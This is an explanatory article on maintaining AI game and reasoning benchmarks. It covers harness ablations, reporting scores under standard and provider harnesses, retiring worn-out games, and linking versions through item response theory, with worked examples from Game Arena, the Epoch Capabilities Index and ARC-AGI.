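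The forge result came from a harness with parts that its author could disable. lmgame-Bench, a 2025 suite, builds its whole harness from modules that can be disabled. It tested 13 models on six existing video games, including Tetris, Sokoban and Super Mario Bros. The perception module turns the screen into text, such as a table of the objects in Sokoban and their coordinates. The memory module supplies recent states and moves, and the model's reflections on what went wrong. The reasoning module switches long step-by-step thinking on or off.

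In the 2025 experiments with this modular design, the harness generally raised scores. The memory module helped most in long puzzles, and the perception module helped most in arcade games with cluttered screens. The models tested read images much less reliably than current ones, so the perception module may now help less. The method remains more useful than the scores because anyone can repeat it with new models.

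Three modules that can each be on or off give 2³ = 8 combinations. Testing the modules one at a time takes fewer runs but can mislead, because one module's effect can depend on whether another is on. Suppose a model scores 10 with neither perception nor memory, 12 with memory alone, 15 with perception alone and 45 with both. Memory adds 2 points when the model can't read the board and 30 when it can. If eight combinations are too many to run, a reasonable compromise is to test five, with all modules off, all on, and each of the three turned off in turn while the other two stay on.

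### What to publish with each score

A suite should report every model with a plain common harness and with the provider's own settings, and give the cost and the harness version for both. The two runs should use the same games and the same reasoning effort. For GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, the entry would look like this:

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Semi-private | Semi-private |
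| Score | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Cost at list prices | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Runs | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | None | None |
| Harness version | Code revision, full prompt, history limit | Code revision, full prompt, interface version, compaction settings |

The harness version matters because even plain harnesses change, as when ARC Prize revised its prompt. After such a change, the maintainer should rerun at least one older model with the new version. If that model's score moves by five points, then a five-point gap between a model tested before the change and another tested after it is weak evidence that one is better.

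Publishing both results is expensive. ARC Prize's twelve semi-private runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $359,000 in total at list prices, and each exceeded the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. A smaller organisation could run the second harness on a random sample of the games. If the score difference between the two harnesses has a standard deviation of 45 points across games, a sample of 20 games would give the average difference with a standard error of about 10 points. That is precise enough to detect a 36-point gap, and running the sample would cost about $9,500 at Astra's average cost per game in the Standard harness.

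## Replacing worn-out games and keeping scores comparable

Rerunning an older model after a harness change shows how much the change affected the scores. Rerunning older models on replacement games likewise lets a maintainer compare new results with old ones. Replacing a game takes a lot of resources, so it's worth checking first whether the current one still distinguishes between models.

### Signs that a game is worn out

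A game adds little to a ranking once the best models get almost the same results in it. The latest Game Arena ratings from Plomecka and colleagues show how much games differ in this respect. The last column covers direct matches between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Game | Rating gap, first to fifth | Expected score, first against fifth | Draws between Opus 5 and Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of Action | 408 | 91% | 1 of 18 |
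| Four in a Row | 304 | 85% | 0 of 10 |
| Chess | 276 | 83% | 0 of 8 |
| Bargaining | 73 | 60% | 12 of 22 |
| Poker | 63 | 59% | 0 of 200 |
| Coin Game | 42 | 56% | 26 of 40 |

Four in a Row still separates the leaders well, although it was solved in 1988. Coin Game, in which two teams collect coins on separate boards, is the closest to wearing out. Its first and fifth models are 42 points apart, with a margin of error of about ±22, so they do differ, but not by much.

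Draws can hide differences in skill. If the stronger of two models wins 70% of the games that have a winner, it leads by 147 rating points when there are no draws. If 65% of the games are draws, its expected score falls to 57% and its lead to 49 points. In Coin Game, a larger board with more coins would make exact ties less likely. Poker has no draws in this matchup, and its small rating gap is probably due more to the luck of the cards. Longer episodes would reduce the effect of luck, but poker is already the most expensive game in the suite to run.

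Maintainers can detect a decisive seat advantage by having models play pairs of games with the seats swapped and counting how often each model wins one. If the first player wins with probability s and the models are equally strong, the probability of such a split is s² + (1 − s)². This is 50% for a fair game, 53% for Dark Hex's first-mover win rate of 61.6%, and 82% if the first player wins 90% of the time. A share of splits near 100% among the leading models means the seat decides almost every game.

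A game can also be redundant because another game gives the same ranking. Lines of Action and Four in a Row, for example, rank the leading models in nearly the same order. Removing a game and recalculating the overall ranking shows how much that game contributes. When Plomecka and colleagues removed each of the ten games in turn, between 10 and 26 of the 741 pairs of models changed order.

### Making a game harder, reducing its weight or retiring it

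It usually makes sense to try a harder setting before retiring a game. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models win more than 90% of their runs in this strategy video game at the easiest setting, but at most 20% at the hardest. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best models had struggled to beat the game only six months earlier. A maintainer could move the leading models to a harder setting and keep the easiest one for smaller models.

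| Sign | First remedy | Retire the game when |
|---|---|---|
| The best models nearly always win | A stronger opponent or harder setting | They also win at the hardest setting |
| The seat decides the result | Starting positions that are even under good play | No such positions separate the models |
| Most games are draws | Longer games or larger boards | Draws remain common |
| Another game gives the same ranking | Half the weight for each | The other game costs less and covers the same ability |

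These rules should be set before the results are known, because removing a game can favour a particular model. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks last in Dots and Boxes, so dropping that game would probably raise its overall rating. Google runs Game Arena and makes Gemini, so it has a particular reason to set the rules in advance. Under the rules above, Dots and Boxes would stay, since 294 points separate its top five models.

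### Joining two versions through shared models

When a harder version replaces an old one, the simplest way to link their scores is to run some models on both. Suppose two models have done this:

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 50% |
| C, a newcomer | Not tested | 65% |

A and B both score 20 points lower on the new version, so C's 65% corresponds to about 85% on the old one. This adjustment stops working near the ends of the scale, since a score of 90% on the new version would convert to 110% on the old one.

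Converting scores with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), avoids impossible results. From the old version to the new one, Model A's log-odds fall by 0.98 and Model B's by 0.85, an average of 0.91. Adding 0.91 to Model C's log-odds on the new version gives it 82% on the old version, and the newcomer's 90% becomes 96%.

Item response theory explains why this works. Fluid Benchmarking chooses questions using a formula in which a model's log-odds of answering correctly are a(θ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. If we treat each version as a single question and assume both have the same discrimination, the drop in log-odds from the old version to the new one is a(b_new − b_old). Ability cancels out, so every model should show the same drop.

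The two earlier ARC-AGI versions provide a rough real example. Chollet and colleagues report that a small network called the Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, while another, CompressARC, scored 20–34% and 4%. The first network's score fell by 37 points and the second's by 16–30 points, but the drops were much closer in log-odds, at 2.2 and 1.8–2.5.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

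Few models have taken every test. Item response theory can work with an incomplete table of results because it estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once, using the values that best predict the available scores. If strong models do badly on a test, the test gets a high difficulty estimate, and a new model that does well on it gets a high ability estimate even if it took no other test.

As with Elo ratings, the results alone don't determine the zero point. They don't determine the unit either, because doubling all the distances while halving the discriminations leaves the predictions unchanged. The maintainer therefore has to choose both, for example by giving two models fixed values.

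Shared instances can link two versions of a test in place of shared models. If a new version keeps 40 of the old instances, a new model's results on those 40 can be compared directly with the old models' recorded results. Nobody has to rerun the old models, which helps when providers have withdrawn them. However, the shared instances are the oldest and the most likely to have leaked. If they become easier relative to the rest of the test, they no longer link the versions reliably.

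The estimated difficulties also help maintainers decide which items to retire. *A benchmark is a sensor* discusses the item information curve, which shows how precisely an item measures ability at each level. Maintainers can use this curve to find items that no longer separate the best models.

### When linking fails

Two shared models are a very small sample. With 200 instances in each version, the 20-point drop in the example has a margin of error of about ±6 points, and that uncertainty carries over to every adjusted score.

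Contamination can bias the link. Suppose half of the 20-point drop occurred because A and B had memorised leaked instances from the old version. Model X had not seen them and scored 72% on the old version, so it would score about 62% on the new one. A new model that scores 60% on the new version gets an adjusted score of 80% and appears well ahead of X's 72%, although it is slightly weaker than X.

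Linking also fails if the new version tests a different ability. If Model A had dropped by 5 points and Model B by 35, the average would still be 20, but it would predict a third model's drop poorly. Such different drops are a reason to publish the two versions as separate tests. The shared models also need scores away from both ends of the scale. If two models score 0% on the new version, we can tell that it is harder, but not how much harder.

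### An index built from 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to whole benchmarks. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combined existing results to compare models that had taken different tests. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and links them through models that have taken several of them. The formula is the same as before, but each benchmark is treated as one item, the model's ability is its ECI, and discrimination is called the slope. Epoch AI says it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which deals with uninformative scores at the ends of the scale.

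The slope affects how long a benchmark lasts. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, 24 points above GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier. At that pace, the best models would go from 20% to 80% in about 22 months on a benchmark like WeirdML and 8 on one like ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* similarly estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

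In 2026 Epoch AI changed to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model's capability. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that one reason for the change was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. Epoch AI publishes the mean with a 90% interval for every model in the index except the two fixed ones, which have no interval because the other models' positions are measured relative to theirs.

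A published ECI score can change even when the model doesn't. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Mantell and Stewart's October newsletter lists it at 166. New results change the estimates for models and benchmarks together, so anyone citing a score should include its date.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. A high score also doesn't show that a model is ready for a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on real tasks from Epoch AI, and neither met the organization's standard for employees.

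The underlying data are also patchier for smaller models, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* acknowledges. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the original paper, calls the work an early attempt and lists more comparable benchmark scores as a goal. Comparable scores matter because the formula has no term for the harness. If one model took a test with tools and another without, the index counts the whole difference in their scores as a difference in capability.

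### Game Arena's fixed average and its replays

In its first release, Game Arena rated its weakest model 0. If it had kept this rule, GPT-6 Luna would now be rated 0 and every rating would be about 78 points lower, even though no model's play had changed. Plomecka and colleagues instead hold the average rating of 15 unchanged models at its original value of 165.49.

This fixes the average rating, but individual ratings can still change. GPT-5.5 fell by 27 points between the two releases, and GPT-5.4 mini rose by 19. GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 5 shrank from 64 points to 35, even though both models stayed the same. New opponents and a different mix of matches can have this effect when one rating covers ten games. Small changes in an old model's rating are therefore not evidence that the model changed.

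The harness had changed for the other eight models of the first release, so Plomecka and colleagues treated each model with its new harness as a new entrant and replayed its games, 34,725 episodes in all. Going by their published totals, this cost about $420,000. The change also made 35,522 earlier episodes obsolete, more than half of those in the first release.

| Model | First release | After replay | Change |
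|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 147 | +101 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 95 | +95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97 | 178 | +81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 100 | +76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 144 | 201 | +57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69 | 122 | +54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 161 | 201 | +40 |
| Grok 4.3 | 60 | 81 | +21 |

Replaying only one or two models and applying the same correction to every model would have produced inaccurate ratings. Adding the average rise of 66 points to every old rating would have put Grok 4.3 about 45 points too high and Opus 4.6 about 36 points too low. Replaying all eight models was the right choice if the new harness was worth adopting. Among all 23 models of the first release, 34 of the 253 pairs changed order, compared with 2 of the 105 pairs among the unchanged models.

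### Changing ARC-AGI-3's scoring after launch

Changing a scoring formula takes much less work than changing a harness if the records of play still exist. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed ARC-AGI-3's human baseline from the second-best tester on each level to the median tester. It also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%, because a player who beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100%.

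Suppose five people completed a level in 9, 12, 16, 20 and 30 actions, and the baseline rises from 12, the second-lowest count, to 16, the median. The score of a model that took 32 actions rises from (12/32)², or 14%, to (16/32)², or 25%. Because the ratio is squared, raising the baseline by a third multiplies every score that stays below the cap by about 1.8.

The same change would therefore raise strong models' scores by many more percentage points than weak models' scores. If every baseline had risen by a third, a score of 0.3% would have become about 0.5%, while a score of 30% could have become more than 50%. ARC Prize reported that scores for people and AI rose by only half a percentage point, but it made the change when the leading models still scored under 1%. If it had waited until July, the published results would have changed far more.

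Even a small change in scoring makes the early figures harder to compare. ARC Prize's launch announcement reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI, while the April edition of *ARC-AGI-3* lists the best model at 0.5%. The new scoring may explain part of the difference. Publishing each model's score under both formulas for one release would show whether it does.

### Three ways to renew a suite

A maintainer can replace questions on a schedule, add games to a running suite or launch a new version.

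| Approach | Example | Useful life | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled replacement | LiveBench | Open-ended, but its leaders have bunched together | Good between neighbouring editions |
| Adding games | Game Arena | Running since August 2025 | Good, with small shifts in old ratings |
| New version | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About five years | Starting point |
| New version | ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | About one year as the newest version | Same format, much lower scores |
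| New version | ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | About six months with providers' own features | No common scale with ARC-AGI-2 |

LiveBench's approach deals with leaks, but Akhtar and colleagues (2026) still found its top five models bunched together. Scheduled replacement also makes new scores harder to compare with older ones. If a suite replaces a sixth of its questions at each update, consecutive editions share most of their questions, but after six updates none of the originals remain. Comparing the first edition with the seventh then requires six links, one between each pair of consecutive editions. If each link has an independent standard error of 1 point, the standard error of the full comparison is about 2.4 points.

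Adding games preserves continuity best. Plomecka and colleagues' removal test also shows that going from nine games to ten reorders at most 26 of the 741 model pairs. The drawback is that every current model has to play the new game.

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult from 2019 to 2024. The best entry in its first competition, in 2020, scored about 20%, and the best in 2024 scored 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid puzzles but required several steps of reasoning, so people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. It also reused 400 public training puzzles from the first version. These can't serve as shared items for comparing scores because they have been online for years, but the same program can attempt both versions because the format is the same. By late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31% on ARC-AGI-2, or 54% with a special harness. The ARC-AGI-2 competition continued in 2026 for open-source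 programs, which had reached only 24%.

ARC-AGI-3 scores can't be compared with scores from earlier versions. The earlier versions count correct answers to fixed puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns a game. The old and new tests share no items, and the leading models scored too close to zero at launch to estimate how the two scales relate. The foundation accepted this loss of comparability to test exploration and goal-setting, which the earlier puzzles could not measure. A maintainer who wants a continuous record should launch the new version while models' scores on the old one still differ, and include some levels easy enough for current models to complete.
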